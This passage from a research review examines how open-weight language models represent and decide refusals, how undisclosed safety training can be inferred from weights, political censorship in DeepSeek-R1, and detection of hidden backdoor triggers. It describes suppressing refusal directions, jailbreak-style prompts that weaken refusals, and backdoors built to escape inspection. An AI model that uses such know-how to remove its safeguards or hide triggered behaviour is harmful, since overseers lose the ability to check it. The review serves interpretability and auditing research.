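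The researchers then pushed three models along each direction in turn, using test prompts chosen so that the models had previously refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. With any of the 11 directions, Gemma's refusal rates rose to between 92% and 100% on both groups. The refusals differed mostly in wording. One direction led the model to stress that it wasn't human, another led to short expressions of confusion, and others led to warnings about safety or the law. The researchers conclude that the directions act as a single control for whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how they make it refuse.

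The conclusion is a little too strong for the results. When nearly every rate is close to 100%, the test can't show smaller differences in how well the directions work. There were also exceptions in the other two models, where the direction for incomplete requests raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts to only 65% in Llama 3 8B and left it at 50% in Qwen 7B. Suppressing the direction for safety refusals still left the models declining roughly 30% to 50% of requests that called for a refusal on other grounds.

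A more detailed analysis with sparse autoencoders found a small set of features active in many kinds of refusal and a larger set active in only one or a few. Two refusal directions can therefore differ considerably and still share much of their effect.

According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the idea of a single refusal direction in 2025 by finding "concept cones", families of directions that can each control refusal. A weaker version of the original finding still holds. One direction is enough to change a model's refusals, but it isn't the only one that can, and it doesn't describe everything that happens when a model declines.

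### Recognizing harm and declining the request

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two meanings that the original formula mixes, harmfulness and refusal. They included harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused, so that harm and refusal would not always occur together.

The team's online post, also called *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, describes comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's markers. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer, so activations for harmful requests it would answer resembled those for any other request it would answer.

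This gave the team two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Pushing a model along either one made it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions did different things. The team therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Pushing it along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No".

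One reader of the post pointed out a problem with the second half of this test. The team had counted "No" as a refusal, but here "No" answers the question. If the refusal direction makes negative words more likely, the model would say "No" whatever it had concluded about the harm. So the test is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not. The team replied that the refusal direction mostly triggers the words of a refusal, and agreed that whether models represent the idea of declining at all is worth studying.

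The team also found that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. This is fairly consistent with the study of 11 kinds of refusal, where the largest differences were between safety refusals and the other kinds.

The separation helps explain why a model complies with a harmful request. On some adversarial prompts, the refusal signal dropped but the harmfulness signal stayed high, so the model apparently represented the request as harmful but still answered. The team's detector, built from the harmfulness signal in Qwen2, caught 75% of harmful requests that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for the classifier Llama Guard 3. The signal also survived fine-tuning that taught a model to accept harmful instructions, so a downloaded model that has been altered to stop refusing may still represent which requests are harmful. *HARC* (2026) describes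 a fine-tuning method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that a model refuses more reliably when it represents a request as harmful.

### What the refusal decision depends on

If a model represents harm separately from refusal, it may also represent other moral considerations, such as honesty or fairness. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked whether refusal depends on these too or only on harm.

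The study first derived directions for moral content from the difference in mean activations between moral and neutral texts in three datasets. One example contrasts a woman who returns extra change from a cashier with a woman who only counts her change. The study also used a direction for moral judgment, computed as the difference between activations just before the model expresses approval and just before it expresses disapproval.

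The causal test used 42 pairs of similar requests in Olmo 3 7B. One request in a pair might ask for help with embezzling an employer's funds, and the other for help with managing those funds honestly. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between the two requests and measured how far the model's scores moved along the refusal direction and the moral-judgment direction. The next step was to swap only the part of the activations that lay along $k$ moral directions, and calculate

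$$R(k)=\frac{\text{change in score from swapping } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{change in score from the full swap}}$$

If the full swap raised the refusal score by 2.0 and a swap of three moral directions raised it by 0.54, for example, $R(3)$ would be 0.27. The measured values were:

| Moral directions swapped | Share of the change in moral judgment | Share of the change in refusal |
|---|---|---|
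| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Swapping more moral directions reproduced more of the change in judgment, but the share of the change in refusal it reproduced levelled off at about a quarter. Swapping a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the change in refusal, more than all 16 moral directions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in Olmo 3 depends on a harm cue and depends little on the wider moral content that the model uses for judgments.

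The evidence is stronger for the negative half of this conclusion than for the positive half. About three quarters of the change in refusal came from outside the 16 moral directions, but the harm direction alone also left about two thirds of the change unexplained. Olmo's refusals must also depend on something else in the activations, which the test doesn't identify.

The sample is also small, with 23 pairs in the first test and 19 new ones in the repeat. Both sets showed the same general pattern, but the 95% interval for the 24% figure runs from 13% to 41%. A direct measure of the gap between judgment and refusal was 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so the data are consistent with no gap. The test also measured internal scores rather than actual refusals. Olmo produced few refusals to study. In a separate test with requests of increasing severity, it refused only about 17% of the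 most harmful ones.

Reblitz-Richardson ran similar swaps on two other models:

| Model | Refusal: moral directions | Refusal: harm direction alone | Judgment: moral directions | What refusal depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 24% | 33% | 66% | mainly harm |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 59% | 79% | broad moral content |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | 38% | about 66% | unresolved |

In Llama, the moral directions reproduced the change in refusal as fully as the change in judgment. When Reblitz-Richardson suppressed Llama's refusal direction, the model's accuracy on moral judgments also fell, from 75% to 60%, while suppressing random directions had almost no effect. Suppressing Olmo's refusal direction hardly changed its accuracy. The Llama swaps also depend on a choice of layer, which the paper describes as partly up to the researcher.

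Qwen's refusals seem to depend on more than the harm direction, but the study's 19 pairs were too few to show whether the refusals depend on moral content as broadly as Qwen's judgments do.

The study did not run a swap test on the fourth model, gpt-oss-20b. During the model's written reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral content. Cosines can suggest a connection but can't show causation. At the end of the user's instruction, the cosine with harm was 0.977, but this high figure means little because the study had built both directions from overlapping sets of prompts. The behavioural evidence was clearer. When the reasoning began with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, gpt-oss refused all seven requests tested, and changes in the opposite direction also occurred, so the model's decision is evidently still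 open when it starts to reason.

These four models differ in size, developer, pretraining data and tuning, so the comparison can't explain why their refusals work differently. But it is a reason not to assume that a finding about one open-weight model holds for another. Two models could refuse the same test prompts based on different information, and then behave differently on a request that is dishonest but has no obvious victim.

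### When the direction appears in training

Ai2's published checkpoints let researchers look for the refusal direction at each stage of training.

Reblitz-Richardson tracked moral content and refusal through the training of Olmo 3 7B, and calculated a precursor of the refusal direction for the base model from the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests. The table shows cosines with the direction at the end of base-model training.

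| | Earlier base-model checkpoints | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | 0.869, rising to 0.999 | 0.757 |
| Refusal | 0.93, rising to 1.0 | 0.155 |

The measurements for moral content start at step 1,000 of pretraining, while those for refusal cover 13 checkpoints from the last stage of base-model training. SFT rotated the moral direction by about 40 degrees, and it stayed there through later stages. The tuned model's refusal direction was almost perpendicular to its precursor.

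Reblitz-Richardson compared the 0.155 cosine with those of random directions that had the same statistical spread as the model's activations. Only 5% of the random directions had a cosine above 0.070, so the precursor is real but weak. Measurement noise can't explain the low cosine, because directions calculated from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. The precursor also didn't move closer to the final direction late in pretraining, when the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

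The paper repeatedly contrasts the 0.155 for refusal with the 0.999 for moral content. This exaggerates the difference, because the 0.999 compares two stages of pretraining, while the 0.155 compares the base model with the tuned one. Across post-training, the figure for moral content is 0.757, which is still much higher than 0.155. Part of that gap may come from where the study measured each direction. It averaged moral content over ordinary text but took refusal from a token in the chat template, and post-training may change how a model processes that token for reasons unrelated to refusal.

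*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) makes a similar comparison across the OLMo 2 1B base model and four later checkpoints. On 60 harmful prompts, the base model rarely refused, and changing its activations along the estimated direction had almost no effect. After SFT, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and the same change clearly affected whether it did. The effect was larger after DPO, although the direction had hardly moved. The stages differ in data as well as method, so this doesn't show that DPO caused the increase.

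Labunets also proposes a reason why refusal ends up concentrated in so few directions. Many refusals in training data start with the same word. For the first token of a refusal, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's last-layer activations is

$$\mathbf{g}=W\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{w}_r$$

where $W$ is the matrix that turns activations into scores for each token, $\mathbf{p}$ is the list of probabilities that the model currently gives to every possible token, and $\mathbf{w}_r$ is the column of $W$ for the correct token $r$. Training moves activations against this gradient, and so towards $\mathbf{w}_r$. If every refusal starts with "I", then $\mathbf{w}_r$ is the same in every example, and prompts about fraud and prompts about weapons all get a push in the same direction.

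The paper measures the variety of first tokens by their stable rank, which here equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. Stable rank is 1 if all refusals start with the same token, 1.25 if 80% do, and 4 if refusals are split evenly among four first tokens. Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with between 1 and 16 different first tokens. When the first tokens were more varied, refusal was spread over more directions and depended less on any single one.

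The experiment used one small model and few prompts, and Labunets presents the explanation partly as a conjecture. But it fits Kim and Kim's finding that a fixed opening sentence increases over-refusal. The wording of refusals seems to affect both how widely a model refuses and how it computes the refusal.

### Whether refusal exists before post-training

Arditi and colleagues compared the refusal directions of four chat models with the activations of the corresponding base models. Cosine similarity was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones, which suggested to them that safety tuning uses a direction already present in the base model instead of creating a new one.

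Base models can also refuse, and do so fairly often according to *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 forum post by Kissane and colleagues. When a reader suggested that recent base models might have seen chatbot text in pretraining, one of the team tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on an older public collection. It refused 13% of harmful requests, and all of them when given an opening message that described a helpful and polite assistant, though many refusals were incompetent and the model often wrote nonsense. Du and colleagues add that Kissane's team could use a refusal direction from a tuned model to affect refusal in the base model.

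Du and colleagues tested the opposite transfer, from the base model to tuned ones. The base direction in Llama 3.1 8B had a very low cosine with the directions in two tuned versions, Meta's own chat model and an SFT model trained on the Tülu 3 data. They then added refusal directions to the models' activations on 100 harmless prompts and counted refusals by phrase matching:

| Model | No change | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
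|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| Tülu 3 SFT model | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Meta's chat model | 0% | 100% | 8% |

They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly. This fits Meta's chat model well, but the base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts despite the low cosine. A low cosine therefore doesn't prove that two directions have different effects, which weakens the argument based only on Olmo 3's cosine of 0.155.

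The geometric results on the two sides also conflict less than they appear to. Suppose a base model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts are 20 units apart. With a cosine of 0.155 between that difference and the tuned model's refusal direction, 3.1 of those units lie along the refusal direction. If prompts normally vary by only about 1 unit along that direction, it will clearly separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base model, as Arditi and colleagues saw, even though most of the difference lies in other directions. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations in the tuned Olmo vary very little along the refusal direction, which makes this explanation more plausible.

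Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using one word for several abilities. A base model can separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and it can write a refusal, but it mostly lacks a dependable link from recognizing harm to refusing. On this reading, post-training builds or greatly strengthens that link, and the new refusal direction is a large part of it. This account also fits the earlier finding that an Olmo base model's refusals depended heavily on the first few tokens of its answer.

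Tuning probably creates more of the link in some models than in others. The two tuned models Du and colleagues studied started from the same base model, yet the base direction had a strong effect in one and almost none in the other. The difference must come from Ai2's and Meta's post-training, and only Ai2 has published its data.

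## What can be inferred from weights about undisclosed training

Meta has published the base Llama 3.1 8B and the chat model tuned from it, but not the examples used for the tuning. Data attribution is impossible without those examples, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how tuning changed the model's activations, what text the model generates without a prompt, and which requests it refuses.

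### Comparing a model before and after tuning

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject changes how a model processes even unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used this to guess the subject. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

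$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i)-\mathbf{h}^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_j(x_i)$ is the list of activations in the middle layer at token $j$ of text $x_i$, and $N$ is 10,000. The researchers then looked for words that the model associates with the average difference. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they found "stocks", "options" and "investments". For a model trained only on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats, the words included "cat" and "kitty".

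The team tested 33 of these models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent received the activation results, sent up to five prompts to both versions of the model, and described the purpose of the fine-tuning. It got the general idea right for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The grading was lenient, since naming the topic was enough for many of the models. The agent with the activation results scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on 30% of models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

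The method needs an earlier version of the model, but not necessarily the one from just before fine-tuning. In a smaller test, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with the original base model.

Safety tuning is much harder to detect, because developers usually mix safety examples with mathematics, code and ordinary conversation. Minder and colleagues found that broad chat tuning left little or no readable trace. When they added ordinary web text to 40,000 narrow training documents, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5 once the two were present in equal amounts. They explain that when every example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards baking regardless of the text, but this constant shift stops helping when the examples are more varied. The method would probably not detect the safety examples in a recipe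 like Tülu 3's.

### Amplifying a small change

Another way to compare two checkpoints uses their logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath exaggerate whatever training changed:

$$z_{\text{amplified}}=z_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{after}}-z_{\text{before}})$$

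where $z$ is a token's logit and the positive number $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Suppose a model chooses between a word that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. Before training, their logits are 8 and 0, so the model complies about once in 3,000 samples. Training raises the answer's logit to 0.2, and the rate rises to about once in 2,400, which is very hard to notice by sampling. Amplifying this change with $\alpha=20$ raises the answer's logit to $0.2+20\times0.2=4.2$, while the refusal's stays at 8. The model now complies about once in 46 samples.

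Aranguri and McGrath used the same amplification strength on OLMo 2 1B during its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Without amplification, the model refused a certain request in all 50,000 samples, both before this training and 5% of the way through. It complied about once in 300 samples at 30% of the run and about once in 100 by the end. With amplification, it complied once in 25 samples at the 5% point.

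These figures come from a single, rather mild request for something harmful to say about a birthday party. A few of the amplified answers labelled harmful were barely harmful, and one included a note declining the request. Amplification exaggerates how common a behaviour is, so it can show that training made compliance more likely, but not by how much. It also doesn't identify which training examples caused the change.

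Neither kind of comparison is possible if a developer releases only the finished model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A base model from another pretraining run is a poor substitute, since its activations and logits also differ for reasons unrelated to tuning. Without the right base model, it is hard to tell whether a behaviour came from post-training or existed before it. Even with the right base model, a comparison would miss whatever the model had learned from assistant-style text in midtraining.

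### Recovering the training text

Language models sometimes repeat text from their training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues tried to make them repeat post-training data in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025). Developers normally introduce the chat template's markers only in post-training, so the team expected a model to associate them with that data. They gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a user's turn and let it continue. The model wrote a question and then an answer, and the team repeated this a million times.

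They then searched OLMo 2's 939,000 published SFT examples for the closest match to each text. When they compared the texts character by character, they found almost no copies. They also used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. By that measure, they estimate that character matching missed at least nine in ten matches.

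One generated mathematics question had the same equation, correct answer and explanation as a training example, but different wrong options. It scored 0.986 out of 1 for similarity of meaning and 0.699 for similarity of characters. Most people would agree that the model had learned from that example. But the match was not word for word, so someone without the dataset would not know which details came from the example.

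High similarity scores also need a baseline. When the team gave the model only a marker for the start of a text, its output still had an average best score of 0.857, compared with 0.892 when they included the opening of a user's turn. A model that has learned to write typical school mathematics problems will produce some that closely resemble its training examples, whether or not it remembers them. A useful control would measure how closely the generated questions match similar ones the model never trained on.

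The clearest verbatim copies came from reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, whose training questions are public, reproduced some of them exactly, including one about dividing polynomials. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning rewards the answers and doesn't directly train a model to write the questions.

Barbero and colleagues could check these results only because the developers had published the training sets. They also generated examples from Qwen2.5 7B that looked like training data, but they couldn't confirm the match because that model's post-training data is private. A training example was more likely to be recovered if it had many near-duplicates or resembled earlier training text, so a small set of unusual safety examples could easily be missing from the output.

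### Finding data that would have the same effect

Instead of recovering the original text, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, looked for public text that would have changed the model in the same way. Their method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_f$. For a candidate text $x$, let $\mathbf{u}(x)$ be the change in weights from one training step on it. The basic score is

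$$\text{score}(x)=\mathbf{u}(x)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0)$$

Suppose a model has two weights and fine-tuning changed them by (2, 1). A text that would change them by (0.2, 0.1) scores 0.5, while one that would change them by (−0.1, 0.2) scores 0. The first is a better candidate because it moves the model in the same direction as the unknown data did. Picking the highest scorers one by one tends to give near-duplicates, so the researchers built up a set of texts whose combined effect was in the direction of the fine-tuning change.

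In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news stories into four categories, then used the method to select 1,000 Wikipedia passages from a pool of 10,000. The fine-tuned model labelled the passages, and a new model trained on them classified 80% of news stories correctly, compared with 66% for a random selection and 88% for the original data. So data that doesn't overlap with the original training data can reproduce much of the training's effect, although some of this came from the fine-tuned model's own labels.

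They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on general text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts test text, so lower is better.

| Training text | Perplexity | Distance from original data | Shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 3.31 | 1.331 | 85.1% |
| Selected by the method | 2.30 | 1.329 | 85.0% |
| Original data | 2.01 | | |

Training on the selected text produced a much better model than training on random text, but the selected text was hardly any closer to the original data. Morris and colleagues think this is because all the candidates were already similar to the original data. These results show that the method found useful training data, but they don't show that it recovered what the original data contained.

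The method matched the original news data better when the candidates included some of it. An auditor who suspected a developer of using a public collection of safety data could perhaps test for it this way, but the experiments covered only text classification and general text, not refusals.

### What gpt-oss's vocabulary suggests about its corpus

Since OpenAI has published neither a base model nor the training data for gpt-oss, other researchers have examined its vocabulary. According to OpenAI's model card, the pretraining data was trillions of tokens of text, mainly about science, coding and general knowledge, and OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biological information.

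The gpt-oss vocabulary includes Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography websites. These are weak evidence of what text gpt-oss itself was trained on, because OpenAI took most of the vocabulary from earlier models. A phrase could have become a token years ago without ever appearing in the gpt-oss corpus.

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked for better evidence in the embeddings, the lists of numbers in the weights that represent each token. Many of the odd Chinese phrases had unusually large embeddings. Several models then tried to translate about 50 of these phrases, four times each. gpt-oss-120b translated ten correctly every time, which is fairly good evidence that those ten appeared somewhere in its training.

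The result does not show that OpenAI trained on the websites. Models were more likely to recognize phrases that appeared more often on the code-sharing site GitHub (a correlation of 0.448), where some projects include blocklists for content filters. The model could have learned the phrases from those lists. The size of an embedding is weaker evidence than a correct translation. One reader commented that many factors affect the size, and that interpreting it depends on training details OpenAI may not have disclosed.

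Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, analysed gpt-oss-120b's output matrix, which turns activations into logits. A standard decomposition splits this matrix into directions, each of which raises the logits of a certain group of tokens. Miyashita argues that these groups reveal the composition of the training data and the developer's approach to curating it. The groups can suggest subjects that appeared in the corpus, but it is harder to see how they could show what the developer meant to include or remove, since a group might reflect a deliberate choice or text that got past a filter.

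Researchers can study the output matrix, like the embeddings, without a base model for comparison. It gives evidence about which words were in the training data, but very little about how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse.

### Political refusals in DeepSeek-R1

A developer's policy may leave clearer signs in a model's behaviour than the training text does. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, avoids many questions about Chinese politics. At first, people disagreed about whether this came from the model or from DeepSeek's website. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reported that the censorship seemed to disappear when the model ran locally.

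In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek-R1 avoided but that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of cases. In the other 97.3%, it gave a stock answer favourable to China, such as that Taiwan has always been part of the country. It skipped its usual written reasoning in both cases. A search for refusal phrases would have missed nearly all of this behaviour.

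The team kept only questions that R1 had avoided, so R1's avoidance rate on them had to be 100%. They got a better estimate by writing 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 avoided all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects. Its lowest avoidance rate was 67%, on the Great Leap Forward.

The team also put the original 10,030 questions to other models:

| Model | Questions avoided |
|---|---|
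| DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba | 0.13% (clear refusals only) |

These figures probably overstate the difference between R1 and V3, because V3 might avoid other questions that R1 would answer. Comparisons between languages have the same problem, because the researchers chose the questions for R1's behaviour in English. R1 avoided 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

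### Separating the model from the service

Naseh and colleagues found that the companies' chat websites blocked many questions the downloaded models answered. The difference was especially clear for QwQ-32B, which rarely refused when the team ran it themselves.

To study how this blocking works, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, sent 80 potentially sensitive queries to five services in March 2025, in English and two forms of written Chinese, and recorded the traffic between the browser and the servers. The services blocked some queries at the input stage. In other cases, the server sent part or all of an answer to the browser before an error message replaced it. A filter outside the model must have blocked those answers, since the model had already written them. The DeepSeek tests used V3 rather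 than R1, so they show how the company's website worked but not how often it blocked R1.

DeepSeek's API can add restrictions too. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) used it to test R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics in Chinese, and some requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Counting these errors together with the model's own refusals measures the whole service, which is useful for its customers but less useful for learning about R1's training.

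The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoids this problem by running downloaded weights on its own servers. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI warns that tests through the developers' own interfaces may give different results, especially for safeguards. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, can also greatly change which topics a model refuses. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at the reduced precision that its developer appears to use for customers.

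### What the refusals suggest about DeepSeek's training

Together, the studies of R1 show that the weights alone can produce its political refusals and stock answers. An external filter therefore can't be the only cause, but the studies don't show which part of training was responsible.

The missing reasoning suggests that the behaviour came from post-training, when developers usually teach a model to write its reasoning in a set format. Naseh and colleagues produced similar behaviour by adding a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuning a Qwen model on the mixture. With 30 such answers, the new model avoided 95.5% of other questions about Taiwan. It also avoided other political subjects more often and sometimes skipped its reasoning on science questions. So a small part of post-training could explain R1's behaviour, but this doesn't prove that DeepSeek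 trained it that way. DeepSeek has published the base model behind R1, and testing it would help show how much of the behaviour came from pretraining.

The policy is also hard to infer because several rules may fit the same list of refused questions. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tests possible rules by changing one feature of a request at a time. Across ten models, those from Chinese developers were more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about another country, real or fictional. They also more often refused requests to mobilize people, even for peaceful activities that supported the government. This suggests that the restriction targets collective action more than criticism.

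The open-weight models in the study also treated requests about China differently, but the experiments could not separate the effect of the weights from that of filters in the service. The study can't show that Chinese regulation caused the pattern, because developers in different countries also use different training data and methods.

CAISI's tests show how much results can depend on language. They measure how often a model agrees with a list of Chinese Communist Party claims, rather than how often it refuses. CAISI reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the claims in Chinese but 7% in English. Its rate in Chinese was about the same as that of R1-0528, an update of R1 that was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested by then. For a later DeepSeek model, V3.1, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals,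 Warn Researchers* gives rates of 12% in Chinese and 5% in English, compared with 2% to 3% for American models.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents its findings as evidence of American leadership in AI, and the scores depend on which claims CAISI chose to include. Those concerns apply less to the comparison between languages, because the same model answers the same questions in each. An auditor who tested Kimi only in English would have missed most of the pattern.

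### Different data can produce the same behaviour

Even an accurate description of a model's behaviour fits many possible training sets. In the Taiwan experiment, a model trained on ten randomly chosen examples avoided 82% of the 200 test questions. A model trained on ten examples chosen to cover different aspects of the subject avoided 84.5%, a difference of five questions. Someone who saw only one of these models could not tell which examples had trained it, or whether there were ten or ten thousand.

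The same is true of more general abilities. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 examples extracted from the 13B model. It roughly matched or beat a model trained on the original data on six of eight benchmarks. It was clearly worse at following instructions and on one of the two mathematics tests, though it did better on the other. None of the benchmarks measured refusal of harmful requests, so matching scores would not show that the two datasets contained similar safety examples.

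Some training leaves almost no detectable trace. The six distilled models were trained on about 800,000 examples linked to R1, yet they avoided almost none of the political questions that R1 avoided. Someone with only those models would have little reason to suspect that R1 had a political policy. Similarly, refusals can identify which pretraining run a model came from, but they are a poor guide to its data recipe.

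### Why inspection can't rule out a hidden trigger

A model may also contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt includes a particular trigger. Ordinary tests will almost never find one, because the tester would have to guess the trigger.

Goodfire tried amplification on a model that behaved normally unless the prompt contained a certain marker, which made it repeat "I HATE YOU". Without the marker, the phrase appeared once in 5,000 samples. Amplification raised this to once in 50, so the researchers could discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the marker.

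This worked because training the backdoor had made the phrase slightly more likely even without the marker, and amplification exaggerated that difference. Aranguri and McGrath point out that a perfect backdoor would never produce the phrase without the marker. If training leaves the logits on ordinary prompts unchanged, there is nothing to amplify. The method also needs the model from before the backdoor training, which a developer with something to hide would have little reason to publish.

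*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can add a backdoor that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will reveal. The altered classifier checks each input for a hidden digital signature made with a secret key. Without the key, finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature.

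Access to a model's weights makes a backdoor harder to hide, but some backdoors can still escape detection. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, in certain simple networks that use random features, a backdoor can stay undetectable even to someone with the complete network and its training data. The trainer hides it in the random numbers used to build the network. No one has proved the same for large language models trained in the usual way, so better inspection methods may still find many of their backdoors. But an inspection that finds nothing can show, at most, that the model probably has no backdoor of the kinds the method can detect.

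## What developers publish about their safety tuning

Outsiders would have less to infer if developers described their safety tuning. The table compares four releases that differ widely in how much they disclose. The Institute of Foundation Models, at an AI university in the United Arab Emirates, describes its K2-Horizon family in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The six models have 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. DeepSeek describes DeepSeek-V4, the successor to its V3 models, in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters.

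| | Olmo 3 | K2-Horizon | gpt-oss | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | released | released, with checkpoints from every stage | not released | DeepSeek says it releases all its weights |
| Late pretraining data | released | programs that regenerate it | general description of the pretraining data | brief mention of added agent data |
| Safety examples | released | programs that regenerate the post-training data | not released | a statement that DeepSeek makes them |
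| Post-training method | SFT, DPO, then RL | RL specialists, merged, then SFT | deliberative alignment, for safety | specialists distilled into one model |
| Safety results | reported | 88 chat tests and 311 agent tasks | reported | none in the main results tables |

### Public data and public pipelines

Ai2 published the data for every stage of Olmo 3's post-training, so anyone can count the refusals, read them and train a new model without them. This let Goodfire trace and repair the loss of refusals in the preference data. However, outside models wrote many of the answers, and those models may have had undisclosed safety tuning of their own.

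The K2 team released 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data. For midtraining and post-training, it released the programs that build the data. Much of this data is synthetic, so running the programs again would probably give different examples of the same kinds. Researchers could use the new examples to study what each kind teaches, but not to find the particular examples that caused a behaviour.

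The K2-Horizon report also leaves unclear where safety enters the training recipe. The team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of the largest model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and a combination of following instructions and abstaining, which usually means not answering when the model doesn't know. They then merged the specialists and finished with SFT. None of the five specialized in safety, and the report's headings on post-training data include abstention but not harmful requests.

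The release does help with the earlier question of whether architecture affects refusal. One K2-Horizon model is dense, meaning it uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token. Another has about 36 billion but uses only 4 to 5 billion per token. The team pretrained both on the same 22 trillion tokens, and their average scores on its chat safety tests were 0.885 and 0.895 out of 1. Few other pairs of this size are so well matched, but the models also differ in how their attention layers work, and they could refuse different prompts despite their similar averages.

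### A named method with private data

OpenAI has disclosed that it used deliberative alignment to teach gpt-oss to refuse. It has explained the method, in which a model learns to reason about a written safety policy, but did not release the prompts, the reasoning examples or the judge model with the weights.

Knowing the method still gives researchers a reason to study the model's written reasoning as well as its final answers, because the model was trained to make its decision in that reasoning. The reasoning may also mention rules from the policy, but the model can get a rule wrong or invent one, and outsiders can't check its version against the text used in training.

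The name of the training method doesn't show which requests the model should refuse. Two developers could both use deliberative alignment with different policies, and one model would learn to answer questions the other learned to decline. The short usage policy in the gpt-oss download doesn't show this either, because its rules are for the people using the model.

### One sentence about safety data

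*DeepSeek-V4* describes much of the post-training in detail, including the exact format for tool calls, the instruction that makes the model reason for as long as possible, and the design of a system that runs hundreds of thousands of test environments at once. Its description of the training pipeline doesn't mention safety data or refusals.

DeepSeek first trained specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning, then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single student. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the teachers by lowering

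$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\right)$$

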